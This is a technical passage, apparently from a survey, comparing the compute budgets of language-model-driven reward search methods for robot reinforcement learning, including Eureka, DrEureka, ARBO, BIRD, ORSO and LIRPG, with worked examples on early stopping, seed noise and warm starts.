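A better language model lowers N, the number of candidates, in the cost formula N × S × c. On AllegroHand, the first 16 rewards in R²E included one that beat the human reward's score of 11.4. On Ant, the best of 20 candidates fell just short of the human reward's score of 6.3, and the best of 40 beat it.

Stronger models seem to need fewer candidates. With GPT-5.6-sol-max, R²E reached 8.0 on Ant and 98% on Pen in a five-round search. With Qwen3-Max, it needed 120 candidates to reach 8.0 and 95%. If the GPT-5.6-sol-max search used the standard 80 candidates, it did at least as well with a third fewer. The evidence is weak because Chang and colleagues measured variation by retraining on the winning rewards, and repeating the whole search could find a different winner.

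The same 80 training runs can be mostly wasted if the language model is weak. Eureka with Qwen3-Coder-Flash scored only 0.16 on the Shadow Hand. Ma and colleagues had found a smaller drop in performance when they replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, whose rewards still matched or beat the human ones on most Isaac tasks.

A good starting point can also reduce N. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the human-written reward as if it were the result of the first round. The resulting rewards did better than both the human-written reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried. On the kettle task, the success rate rose from 11% with the human-written reward to 91% with a revised version.

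None of this changes c, the compute of one inner run. Training an Ant policy takes as long with a reward from GPT-5.6 as with one a person wrote. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs many training runs.

### Search times in 2026

Chang and colleagues timed complete searches on four RTX 4090s, which are consumer GPUs. Each search had five rounds of 16 candidates, the same budget as one Eureka search:

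| Task | Time for the search | GPU-hours | GPU-minutes per candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadcopter | 46 minutes | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant | 48 minutes | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Opening a cabinet | 1 hour 35 minutes | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Shadow Hand | 6 hours 42 minutes | 26.8 | 20 |
| AllegroHand | 11 hours 57 minutes | 47.8 | 36 |
| Kettle | 12 hours 9 minutes | 48.6 | 36 |

Running one search on each of the 14 tasks took about 86 hours in total. The language model cost less than 1 yuan (about $0.14) per search and took one to three minutes per round, or 5 to 15 minutes over five rounds. That is between a tenth and a third of the time for the Ant search, but at most about 2% of the time for the AllegroHand search.

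### What keeps the search affordable

These compute requirements depend on fast simulation. If each policy needed 34 days of experience, as Rudin and colleagues' walking robot did, training 80 policies one after another on a real robot would take about seven and a half years.

The language model also needs information about which quantities a reward can use. Source code is a convenient way to provide this, but a written description can replace it. Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on a humanoid in MuJoCo, where comments in the code explained a long list of numbered observations. The humanoid's forward speed was 7.68 with Eureka's reward and 5.92 with the official one.

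Software must also be able to compute the task score. In Isaac Gym's cabinet task, for example, one line of code checks whether the drawer has opened past a fixed distance. No such test exists for "running naturally", so Ma and colleagues had a person watch the humanoid and write the feedback, with only one new reward per round. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting slower gait to that of the best Eureka agent.

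Finally, an inner run must be long enough for the agent to make some progress. A simulated hand trained from scratch to spin a pen never completed a cycle. Ma and colleagues therefore searched for a reward on the easier task of turning the pen to random orientations, then kept training the same policy with the same reward on the spinning sequence. The hand learned to spin the pen many times in a row without a separate reward search for the harder task.

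### Keeping the search off the real robot

A reward that works in simulation can fail on a real robot. A policy can score well by straining the robot's motors or exploiting errors in the simulated physics, and choosing rewards by simulated score favours those that allow this. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem while keeping the search in simulation.

The researchers first ran Eureka in simulation with its original settings, plus instructions to include reward terms for safe and smooth movement. They then tested the winning policy in simulation while changing one physical quantity at a time, such as friction or the robot's mass, to find the range in which it still worked. GPT-4 used these ranges to propose 16 settings for domain randomisation, which varies the physics during training so that the policy can cope with differences between simulator and reality.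 They trained policies with three seeds for each setting. One reward search and this last stage add up to 128 training runs, all in simulation, and only the policies from the last 48 had to run on the robot.

They tested the method on a small four-legged robot that was meant to run at 2 metres per second:

| Reward and randomisation | Real speed, metres per second |
| --- | --- |
| Original Eureka, no randomisation | 0 |
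| DrEureka's reward, no randomisation | 1.21 |
| Designed by people | 1.32 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 settings | 1.66 |
| DrEureka, best setting | 1.83 |

Most of the improvement over the original Eureka came from the reward, since DrEureka's reward reached 1.21 without any randomisation. The average of 1.66 is fairer to compare with the human design than the best setting's result, because the researchers found that setting by testing all 16 on the real robot. They could not reliably choose it in simulation because each policy had trained under different physics.

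Other methods choose the randomisation by testing policies on the robot between rounds. The two that Ma and colleagues tried took 10 and 20 hours, compared with 3 for DrEureka, and neither produced a faster robot. Testing unfinished policies can also damage a robot, especially on a task with no working controller to start from.

One such task was walking on a yoga ball. The simulator could only model the ball as rigid, while the real one was soft and bouncy. The policy still kept the robot on the ball for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, where a strap supported it in case it fell. Outdoors, with limits on its speed, the robot stayed on for over four minutes.

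## Comparisons at equal budgets: BIRD and ARBO

Several papers since Eureka have proposed a better outer loop and reported higher scores. For example, *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the candidate rewards in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, to choose which one to revise next. It reports better results than earlier methods on 17 simulated robot tasks. It is hard to tell how much of such a gain comes from the outer loop, because papers differ in tasks, language models and learning algorithms.

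Two studies from autumn 2026 compared reward search methods at equal budgets. In September, Li and colleagues compared their own method, ARBO, with five others. In October, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods on a benchmark called BIRD. With one exception, every method in a comparison could test the same number of candidate rewards.

### An agent that reads the whole record

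Eureka gives its language model only the best reward from the latest round. ARBO uses an agent that can look up every earlier candidate, including failures, along with each candidate's score, the training curve of each reward term and any error messages. The agent also keeps notes between rounds. It searches these files with ordinary programming tools, writes a diagnosis, and then chooses how many new rewards to write, up to a cap. Under a fixed schedule, it tries structurally different rewards for the first five rounds and then refines the best one. Whenever 20 rounds pass without an improvement, it goes back to trying structurally different ones for up to five rounds.

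Li and colleagues tested 128 candidate rewards per search on two-handed manipulation, power-grid control and traffic signals, and 72 on walking robots. Every method used the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7, and trained every candidate with the same seed. A reward that crashed still counted towards the budget. Besides Eureka, REvolve and RF-Agent, the comparison included R*, which recombines parts of earlier rewards and refits their numbers, and ShinkaEvolve, a general system for evolving programs.

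| Method | Average success, ten manipulation tasks | Grasp and place | Stack blocks | Tokens read per candidate | Tokens written per candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARBO | 92% | 98% | 81% | 177,000 | 21,700 |
| Eureka | 79% | 53% | 53% | 3,900 | 3,500 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 74% | 33% | 92% | 19,200 | 7,700 |
| RF-Agent | 71% | 37% | 17% | 10,800 | 10,000 |
| REvolve | 66% | 51% | 32% | 3,900 | 3,500 |
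| R* | 64% | 34% | 35% | 3,400 | 6,100 |

Li and colleagues sorted the ten tasks into easy, medium and hard groups. In each group, ARBO's average after 64 candidates was higher than any other method's after 128. On the hard tasks, ARBO stopped improving after about 30 candidates and the other methods had closed most of the gap by the end, so a larger budget largely made up for a weaker outer loop. On the medium tasks, ARBO's lead kept growing.

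The averages depend heavily on a few tasks. Grasping and stacking account for almost 60% of ARBO's lead over Eureka. The table also doesn't show how much results varied between repeated searches, so some of the differences could be luck. RF-Agent did worse than Eureka here, contrary to Gao and colleagues' results, which suggests the ranking of methods depends on the set-up.

Outside manipulation, the benefit varied with how often the task gives feedback. In traffic control, where the delay is measurable at every step, all six methods ended at nearly the same level. In power grid control, where a policy may look fine for days before a blackout, ARBO's best reward produced a policy that completed more of the four-week test scenarios than any other. ShinkaEvolve's policy completed a few, and the other four methods' policies completed none.

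Li and colleagues also hid parts of the record from the agent. On every task they tried, hiding the results of past candidates hurt performance more than hiding the agent's notes. Letting an automatic retrieval system choose which results the agent saw usually hurt less, but still limited the gains. The agent also needs a capable language model. With one that lacked reasoning training, ARBO used up its budget on most tasks without finding a reward that beat the benchmark's own.

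### The time for 128 candidates

The kettle was the slowest of the manipulation tasks, at an average of 134 minutes per candidate, so a full search for it takes

> 128 × 134 minutes ≈ 286 candidate-hours

That is 12 days if the candidates train one after another, or about three days if four train at a time. Li and colleagues used a machine with four RTX 4090s and trained each batch in parallel. Several candidates can share a GPU, so a candidate-hour may take less than a GPU-hour. Chang and colleagues' kettle search used the same model of GPU but took only 36 GPU-minutes per candidate. GPU sharing or different training lengths could explain the difference.

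At 128 candidates per task, the ten manipulation tasks would take about 1,280 candidate-hours for one method and 7,700 for all six. The actual total was somewhat lower because some searches ended early.

ARBO can do less of this training, but its agent reads more tokens. Over 128 candidates, the agent reads about 23 million tokens, 45 times as many as Eureka's language model. If ARBO can stop at 64 candidates, it saves an average of 64 candidate-hours per manipulation task and still reads about 11 million tokens. This tradeoff improves as inner runs get longer, because each skipped candidate saves more training time.

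### Six published methods with forty policies each

BIRD rewrote published methods as different settings of a single program, so that one part of a method could be changed without changing the rest. Its main comparison covers 21 simulated robot tasks. Each search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight candidates, and Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each policy trained for 1 million steps, or 20 million in Assistax. One search took about 7.5 GPU-hours on Assistax and 24 on HumanoidBench. BIRD repeated every search five or ten times per task, so it could measure how much the outcome varies between searches, which Li and colleagues could not do.

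The methods were Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and RDA. RDA (*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to score how well each trained policy visibly carries out each part of the instruction. The search has no access to the benchmark's score.

The differences between the published methods were small. Six of the ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark for robot arms, were too easy to show a difference between them. Every method got full marks on one task. Of the other 20 tasks, RDA, REvolve and RF-Agent each had the highest average on two, and Eureka on one. One of two new methods from the BIRD paper did best on the other 13.

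Equal budgets suit some methods better than others. Five rounds give a tree search little time to use its tree, and Gao and colleagues ran RF-Agent for 11. *REvolve* was built around people's preferences between policies, but here it ran on automatic scores, as it did in Li and colleagues' study. BIRD also covers only robots, so it has no task like the power grid, where the differences between methods were largest.

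### Thirty design choices

BIRD next tested 30 design choices, some from the literature and some new, by adding them one at a time to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks with five seeds each. Only four choices clearly helped. Many of the others helped only on some tasks or with some methods.

The two new methods, ERA-U and ERA-S, came out of a short trial-and-error search over such choices. In both, the language model describes the idea behind a reward before writing the code. Each new policy starts from the best policy found so far, and after training the search keeps the saved version that scored highest on the reward it was trained on. ERA-U scores policies from video, as RDA does, while ERA-S uses the benchmark's reward or success test. On the four hardest Meta-World tasks, ERA-U's success rate was 21 percentage points higher than RDA's. The researchers had developed ERA-U on those tasks,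 but the two new methods still ranked first and second overall when those tasks were excluded.

Some of the improvement may come from the longer training that a warm start allows and not from a better reward. Every search uses the same total number of steps, but a warm-started policy in the fifth round can have trained for 5 million steps, while a policy trained from scratch has trained for 1 million. When Lee and colleagues added warm starts to Eureka on two tasks, the success rate rose only modestly, from 50% to 55%.

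Longer training can matter much more than that. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) compared a reward search with a single training run that used as many episodes as the whole search. A one-legged hopper scored 882 after the longer run on its original reward, compared with 525 for the search. On KeyCorridor, a gridworld task where reward is rare, the search reached 86.7% success and the longer run only 12.9%. A longer run on a reward the language model wrote in one attempt reached 54.8%. So a designer whose reward already teaches the agent something should probably try a longer run before running a search.

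### More rounds or more candidates per round

A search with 80 candidates can train them all at once or revise a single reward 80 times. BIRD tests both extremes and several arrangements in between, using Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks.

With a budget of 16 candidates, how they were split into rounds made no clear difference on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst, so feedback helped.

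With 80 candidates, even that advantage largely disappeared. A single round of 80 had an average success rate one percentage point higher than five rounds of 16. Starting with 40 candidates and shrinking to 5, or growing from 5 to 40, also made almost no difference.

With enough GPUs, one round would take a fifth as long as five. But most of these tasks were easy enough that 80 attempts were very likely to produce at least one good reward. Chang and colleagues found that more rounds worked clearly better on harder tasks, and ARBO's power grid results also support learning from earlier attempts.

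*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) studied a related problem, in which a language model searches directly for control policies rather than for rewards. The median best score reached about 30 within five rounds of revision and about 40 by round 17, then levelled off. For the same total budget, several separate searches of 10 to 20 rounds did better than many single attempts or searches of 30 rounds.

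### Results with a tenth of the training

CARD was the only method in BIRD that didn't have an equal budget. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, designed it to write one reward per round and to skip training for rewards that fail a check. In BIRD it trained about four policies per search, compared with 40 for the other methods, and used about a tenth of the environment steps. It did worse than the others, but by less than the researchers expected given how much less training it did. They take this as a sign that adding candidates to a round has diminishing returns.

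The evidence is indirect, because CARD also differs from the other methods in the information it gives the language model and in how it selects the final reward. The researchers state that they did not study computational efficiency, and the experiment was not designed to find the smallest budget that would be enough.

The development runs for ERA-U support the same conclusion. One early version, which combined parts of the best rewards, used 9.6 million steps per search instead of the usual 40 million, yet its success rate was 15 percentage points higher than RDA's. Another version used 10.7 million steps with early stopping. Without early stopping, it used 24.8 million and its success rate was 13 points lower. The extra training is unlikely to have caused this drop, which is about as large as the uncertainty in each result with three seeds per task. Unlike RDA, these versions also had access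 to recordings of an expert policy.

A direct test by Lee and colleagues shows larger gains from extra candidates. They varied the size of each round in RDA on two hard tasks, plugging in a charger and having a humanoid deliver a package:

| Candidates per round | Policies trained in five rounds | Success rate | Match with the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 20% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 10 | 51% | 0.58 |
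| 4 | 20 | 90% | 0.74 |
| 8 | 40 | 100% | 0.84 |

Each step in the table doubles the compute. The first two doublings added 31 and 39 percentage points of success, and the third added the remaining 10. So the point at which returns start to diminish depends on the task. Four policies may be nearly enough to open a window, while plugging in a charger needs 20 or more.

Language models' first attempts are also fairly close to the rewards that people wrote. BIRD measured this with EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores differences that do not affect the best policy. On Meta-World, the best rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the benchmark's own, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. The average distance rose slightly over five rounds of revision. Later rounds can still improve the policy, since a reward may suit the learner better without resembling the benchmark's.

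### High scores and unnatural movement

A larger budget gives the search more chances to raise the score, which helps only if the score measures what the designer wants. To check whether it does, two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how fully each policy completed its task. For most clips, they also rated how natural the movement looked.

The completion ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on Meta-World, but only 0.26 on HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks. Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two control programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the trained policies. The reference reward is therefore at least partly at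 fault, and the searches with access to it used it to rank their candidates on these tasks.

A search that ranks by such a score will keep a candidate that hops backwards and discard one that walks slightly more slowly. Training more candidates makes it more likely that at least one will find such a trick. BIRD predicts that the gap between score and natural movement will widen as search methods improve, unless the score includes naturalness, but it does not test this by comparing small and large searches. The ratings are also limited evidence, because both raters were co-authors who knew the study's purpose, and they agreed only moderately on the 17 clips they both rated for naturalness.

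Lee and colleagues' results show that extra rounds can improve how well a policy follows its instruction. In the package task, the humanoid was supposed to push a box with both hands. RDA's policy succeeded every time within the first two rounds, but it leaned on the box with its torso, and its match with the instruction was only 0.30. Later rounds raised the match to 0.68, while Eureka reached 0.28 with the same compute. Judged by success alone, those later rounds would have seemed useless. Across the four HumanoidBench tasks, RDA followed the instructions better than Eureka (0.70 against 0.47) but succeeded less often (42% against 52%).

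Those match scores came from GPT-4.1, another language model that can interpret images. In BIRD, the judge's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average for high-scoring policies, nearly twice as much as for weaker ones. People's ratings differed from it by about 0.23 at every level. A judge like this can distinguish a humanoid that walks from one that falls over, but it is much less reliable at choosing between two that walk well. Once most candidates are good, training more of them may add little, because the judge can no longer reliably pick the best one.

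## Stopping poor candidates early: ORSO and related methods

Most of the searches in those comparisons trained every candidate for the same number of steps, including candidates that were clearly failing. A search that stops the poor ones early can try as many rewards with less compute. The risk is stopping a candidate that looks poor early on but would have ended up best.

### Successive halving

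Successive halving, a standard method for tuning learning algorithms, trains all candidates briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats. Suppose a search has 16 candidates and a full run takes 1,000 epochs (rounds of gathering experience and updating the policy):

| Candidates in training | From epoch | To epoch | Epochs used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0 | 125 | 2,000 |
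| 8 | 125 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The total is 5,000 epochs, compared with 16,000 for training all 16 candidates in full, so the cost ratio falls from 16 to 5.

### When learning curves cross

Successive halving works if the ranking at epoch 125 resembles the ranking at epoch 1,000. Suppose that two of the 16 rewards, A and B, have these learning curves, where t is the epoch:

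> A: score = 0.6 × (1 − e^(−t/100))
>
> B: score = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−t/500))

The policy trained on A learns quickly and levels off at 0.6. The one trained on B learns slowly but keeps improving:

| Epoch | Score with A | Score with B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 125 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 250 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

If at least eight other candidates score above 0.20 at epoch 125, the search drops B, although B would have ended well ahead of A. A later cut may not help, because the two curves cross only at about epoch 545. Training all 16 candidates to epoch 500 would use 8,000 epochs and still rank A first. Ranking candidates by how fast they are improving would also favour A at epoch 125, but by epoch 250 it would favour B, which is then improving more than twice as fast as A.

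These curves are invented, but Faust and colleagues found winning robot rewards whose agents performed best only very late in training. Methods that adjust a reward by gradients over short stretches of training have a similar bias.

### How ORSO divides the training time

Successive halving never returns to a candidate it has dropped. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is more flexible and treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. In that problem, a player faces slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between trying all the machines and using the one that looks best. In ORSO, the machines are candidate rewards, and each play is a slice of training equal to 1% of a full run. Unlike a slot machine's payout, a candidate's results change as the search uses it, because its policy gets better with training.

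ORSO keeps a separate policy for every candidate. It picks a candidate, trains that candidate's policy for one slice, measures the task score, and picks again. The rule that worked best for picking is called Doubling Data-Driven Regret Balancing, or D³RB. It gives the next slice to the candidate with the lowest value of

> d · √n

Here n is the number of slices the candidate has had, and d is an estimate of how far its policy falls short of the best possible one. All candidates start with the same small d, so the first slices go to each in turn. After each slice, the algorithm checks whether the candidate it has just trained is doing worse than its d allows:

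> average + d/√n + margin < highest value of (average − margin) among all candidates

The average is the candidate's mean task score over all its slices so far. The margin allows for noise and shrinks as the candidate gets more slices. If the inequality holds, the algorithm doubles d. The rule keeps d · √n roughly equal across candidates, so a candidate whose d has doubled once gets about a quarter as many slices as one whose d has not doubled, and one whose d has doubled twice gets about a sixteenth.

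ORSO replaces the whole set of candidates when one has trained for a full run, or when every candidate falls too far behind the best policy from earlier sets. The language model writes half of the new rewards by revising the best one so far and the other half from scratch, and all the policies start again.

A slow candidate such as B therefore stays in the search, but may not get enough training for its quality to show. If B's d doubles once, early on, B will have trained for about 250 epochs when A completes 1,000. B's score will be 0.35, and ORSO will then discard it with the rest of the set.

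### The guarantee and its assumption

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much training ORSO can waste. They measure waste by regret, which is the gap between the best possible policy's score and the current policy's score, added up over all the slices a candidate gets. With high probability, every candidate satisfies

> regret ≤ 6 · d\* · √(n\* + 1) + 5c · √( (n\* + 1) · ln(K · ln T / δ) )

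In this formula, n\* is the number of slices the leading candidate has received, K is the number of candidates, T is the total number of slices, c is a constant, and δ is the probability that the limit fails. The product d\* · √n\* is normally the leading candidate's regret. The first term therefore limits any candidate's regret to about six times that amount, and the second term allows for noise.

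The proof assumes that one candidate leads throughout. After any number of slices, its total score must be at least as high as any other candidate's after the same number, and its average score must keep rising. These conditions allow the leader to learn slowly.

This assumption rules out many of the cases where early stopping goes wrong, but it can also hold for a candidate that another later overtakes. Over 1,000 epochs, A's average score is 0.54 and B's is 0.51, because B spends a long time at low scores. A's cumulative score is higher than B's throughout the run, so A counts as the leader, and the guarantee compares the search with training on A. ORSO makes its final choice by the latest scores rather than the averages, so it can choose B, but only if B has had enough slices to overtake A.

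### Savings compared with an even split

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six Isaac Gym tasks, with GPT-4 writing the rewards. They compared it with an even split that trains every candidate for a full run, as Eureka does. They tried budgets of 5, 10 and 15 full training runs and sets of 4, 8 and 16 candidate rewards. With the largest budget, ORSO's average score was 56% higher than that of the even split. The rewards it selected also beat those written by the benchmark's designers once the budget reached 10 full runs.

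Some of this gain may come from screening out faulty rewards rather than from the selection rule. Before any training, ORSO discards rewards that crash or return infinite values, and replaces them until the set is full. The even split has no such check, and some of its sets contained many faulty rewards.

The paper claims that ORSO needs up to eight times less compute, based on the time taken to match the designers' rewards. ORSO on one GPU took about as long as the even split on up to eight GPUs. Zhang and colleagues estimated these times from the length of one training iteration. Their version of ORSO trains one candidate at a time, so someone with 16 available GPUs might still get a result sooner from the even split, though it would use more compute in total.

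Simpler selection rules also did much better than the even split when there were up to 16 candidates. They did worse in a harder test on the simulated ant, where ORSO had to choose from 48 or 96 fixed rewards with a budget of 15 full runs. One of these rules, explore-then-commit, trains each candidate for five slices, or 5% of a full run, then gives all the remaining training to the one with the best average. Its choices did not beat the designers' reward on average, while D³RB consistently found a good reward. This suggests that 5% of a full run was too short a trial in this test, though Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures partly to chance in training.

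They then trained policies on all 96 rewards with five seeds each. The rewards that ORSO had chosen in its repeated searches ranked first, fifth and eighth. Even the eighth averaged 9.55, compared with 10.24 for the best. ORSO had used 15 full runs per search, less than a sixth of the 96 needed to train each candidate once.

The same table helps explain why the savings were so large. Half of the 96 rewards scored less than half as much as the best one, while 13 were within 10% of it. A selection rule could therefore do well by avoiding the poor half and settling on any of those 13. If only one of the 96 were good, and training with it improved slowly at first, the same budget would be much less likely to find it.

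### Routine truncation in MLREF

Many searches simply train every candidate for a fraction of a full run and never test whether the ranking holds. *MLREF* builds rewards from a pool of reusable terms, and gives each candidate 3,000 epochs during the search. It then trains new policies on the winner for 20,000 epochs, with five seeds. Each task gets three separate searches, with nine rounds of three candidates, and the best of the three searches supplies the final reward:

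> 3 × 9 × 3 = 81 candidates
>
> 81 × 3,000 = 243,000 epochs ≈ 12 full runs

Without truncation, the search would take 81 full runs. The final test adds 5, for a total of about 17.

On the three tasks the researchers used to test parts of the method, the reward with the highest search score also did best in the final test when the method was complete. When they removed a part, the search often picked rewards that scored well at 3,000 epochs but did worse in the final test, which they call overfitting.

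But the length of training and the seeds both change between the search and the final test. A reward could fail because its advantage disappears after 3,000 epochs, or because it won the search by luck. Retraining the winner for 3,000 epochs with five new seeds would help separate these explanations, and would take 15,000 epochs, less than one full run.

### Screening before training

A search saves the most compute on a poor candidate by never training an agent on it. Sun and colleagues' CARD method stores recordings of earlier policies and checks whether a new reward ranks the successful attempts above the failed ones. This check requires no simulation or training, because the program only calculates the new reward for steps it has already recorded.

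The check compares average reward per step, because successful attempts often end early. A success that earns 1 point per step for 50 steps has a total of 50, while a failure that earns half a point per step for 200 steps has a total of 100, so comparing totals would rank the failure higher. A reward passes if enough of the successful attempts score higher than the failed ones. Otherwise CARD skips training and shows the language model which attempts the reward ranked wrongly. CARD always trains an agent on the first candidate, because there are no recorded attempts yet.

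A reward can pass this check and still be useless for learning. A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise ranks every success above every failure, but an untrained agent may never earn the 1. The recordings also contain only behaviour that earlier policies produced, so the check can miss a way to exploit the new reward that none of those policies tried. On a task that no policy has solved, there are no successes to compare with the failures.

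Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, screen without any recordings. A language model writes K rewards for the same task, and the method measures how often each reward term recurs:

> uncertainty = 1 − (number of the K rewards that contain a matching term) / K

Two terms match if their text or meaning is at least 95% similar. A term's uncertainty is the share of rewards that lack it, so with 16 rewards, a term found in 12 has an uncertainty of 0.25 and a term found in only one has 0.94. The method removes rewards whose terms duplicate those of another, then tunes the weights in the remaining rewards by training policies with different settings. Yang and colleagues report that it found better rewards and searched more efficiently than earlier methods on 35 simulated tasks.

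Removing duplicates is fairly safe when the search later tunes the weights, because two rewards with the same terms then lead to much the same result. But terms that look alike can behave very differently. Eureka's ineffective penalty on spinning speed, exp(−10 × (speed − 5)), would grow with speed if the −10 were 10, and a text comparison might treat the two versions as the same.

How often a term recurs also measures how familiar the idea is to the language model, not how well an agent learns from it. Yang and colleagues found that rare terms can be useful new ideas, so they give uncertain rewards extra tuning, which uses some of the training saved by screening.

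### Warm starts and shared experience

Warm starts also shorten inner runs. ROSKA, for example, starts new policies from a mixture of the best earlier policy's weights and random weights. If each warm-started run needs a fifth of the usual training, a search over 80 candidates takes as much training as 16 full runs instead of 80.

With a warm start, a candidate's score depends partly on the policy it inherited, as in population-based training. Starting every candidate in a round from the same policy removes this difference within the round, but still favours rewards that encourage behaviour similar to that under the previous reward. If a new reward requires a different gait, the policy must first unlearn the old one. A useful control would be to continue training on the old reward for the same number of epochs, to show how much of the improvement comes from extra training alone. The practical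 benefit of warm starts is uncertain, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found no clear gain from them.

Candidates can also share experience. Some learning algorithms store each state, the action taken and the next state. None of these depends on the reward, so the program can calculate a new reward for each stored step and train on the result. LaRes does this with one store shared by all its candidates.

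Sharing experience saves simulation time but not learning time, so it helps little when simulation is a small part of the run. It also doesn't suit PPO, which discards old experience. The stored steps come from policies trained on other rewards, so they are less useful when a new reward calls for behaviour that those policies didn't show. The agent must then estimate the value of actions that don't appear in the data, and it may overestimate them.

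Shared experience also makes the scores harder to interpret. If one agent discovers how to grasp a cup, agents trained on the other candidate rewards can learn from the recording. This helps them, but the scores no longer show which rewards would have led an agent to discover the grasp on its own.

### Luck in single-seed scores

Even if every candidate trains from scratch for a full run, the highest-scoring one is likely to be worse than its score suggests. It probably had both a good reward and a lucky seed, and the luck will not carry over to the next training run.

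Suppose that the true average scores of 80 candidates are spread around 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and that luck with the seed adds or subtracts another 10 points in a typical run. If both follow a normal distribution, the highest of 80 single-seed scores will be about 94. The best estimate of the winner's true average is

> 60 + (94 − 60) × 10² / (10² + 10²/S)

where S is the number of seeds per candidate. With one seed, the fraction is one half, so the true average is about 77 and the score overstates it by 17 points. More seeds reduce the error:

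| Seeds per candidate | Training runs | Winner's score in the search | Winner's true average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 94 | 77 |
| 3 | 240 | 88 | 81 |
| 5 | 400 | 87 | 82 |

The score in the formula changes with S, as the table shows. Five seeds use five times as much compute as one and improve the chosen reward by only about 5 points, but they also make its score much more accurate. If the designer only needs an accurate score, retraining the winner with five new seeds corrects the reported score with five extra runs, although it doesn't help find a better candidate.

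A compromise is to train all 80 candidates once, then train the top ten with four more seeds each, for 120 runs in total. In this example, those ten include the candidate that would have won with five seeds for every candidate more than 80% of the time.

Real searches can be this noisy. In MLREF's final test on the Shadow Hand, its chosen reward scored an average of 11.75 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.69. The same reward evidently trained good policies with some seeds and poor ones with others, so one run is weak evidence of the reward's quality.

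ORSO's safety margin does not fully solve this problem. All the slices for a candidate train the same policy, so if an unlucky seed leaves that policy stuck, the score will stay low however many slices are added. Only training a second policy on the same reward would show that the seed caused the low score.

Early stopping can save enough compute to run those extra seeds. Successive halving with 16 candidates and three seeds per candidate takes 15,000 epochs, slightly less than training each candidate once in full. The extra seeds make it less likely that the search drops a good reward because of one unlucky run. The search would still drop B, because B's average score at epoch 125 is low no matter how many seeds the search uses.

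## Learned intrinsic rewards and the bias of short horizons

Stopping poor candidates early reduces the compute a search needs, but each surviving candidate still needs its own training run. Sorg and colleagues' gradient method needs no separate candidates, but it works only for agents that decide by planning.

For an agent that learns, the algorithm must calculate how a small change in the reward would have altered the policy's next update, and whether the altered policy would have done better at the task. Each additional update in the calculation takes more memory, so most methods include only the next few. A reward chosen this way may work poorly for the rest of training.

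### Two updates and the chain rule

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, add a learned "intrinsic" reward to the task's own "extrinsic" reward, such as the points in a game. One neural network, with weights θ, is the policy. Another, with weights η, computes the intrinsic reward from the state and the action. After each batch of experience, their algorithm LIRPG makes two updates:

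> θ′ = θ + α · (gradient of extrinsic return + λ · intrinsic return, with respect to θ)
>
> η′ = η + β · (gradient of extrinsic return, with respect to η)

Here α and β are step sizes, and λ is the weight of the intrinsic reward. The policy learns from both rewards, but the intrinsic reward changes only to increase the extrinsic return.

The weights η affect the extrinsic return J only through the policy, so the chain rule splits the second gradient into two factors:

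> dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ′) · (dθ′/dη)

The factor dθ′/dη is the effect of a small change in the reward on the new policy weights, which the algorithm can calculate from the update formula. The factor dJ/dθ′ is the effect of a small change in those weights on the extrinsic return. Suppose a robot touches a cup and then lifts it, which earns extrinsic reward. A larger intrinsic reward for touching would have made touching more likely, and the gradient of the extrinsic return also points towards more touching. The product of the two factors is therefore positive, so the algorithm raises the intrinsic reward for touching.

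LIRPG estimates J for the new policy without extra environment steps. It reuses the old episode rather than running a new one, and reweights each action by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose it than the old policy was.

The calculation covers only one update, so it credits a reward only for its effect on the next policy. LIRPG treats the old weights θ as constants, even though they also depended on the reward through all the earlier updates. It also ignores how θ′ will affect later updates.

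### Results on Atari games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to a standard learner, A2C, on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. The agents with a learned reward beat plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine. On 13 games they also beat agents that received a small constant bonus for staying alive.

The comparison favours LIRPG because the researchers tuned it for each game but left plain A2C at its default settings. For each game, they tried six values of λ and four of another setting, then reported the best result. If they tried every combination, the tuning took at least 24 training runs per game, although LIRPG itself needs only one.

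Their test on five simulated robots is fairer because they did not tune LIRPG for each robot. They made the tasks harder by giving the extrinsic reward only every 20 steps. Over ten seeds, LIRPG improved PPO on four robots and made it worse on the ant. They also trained policies on the intrinsic reward alone, which worked about as well as the mixture on three robots, worse on the hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The intrinsic reward evidently contained much of the information in the extrinsic reward.

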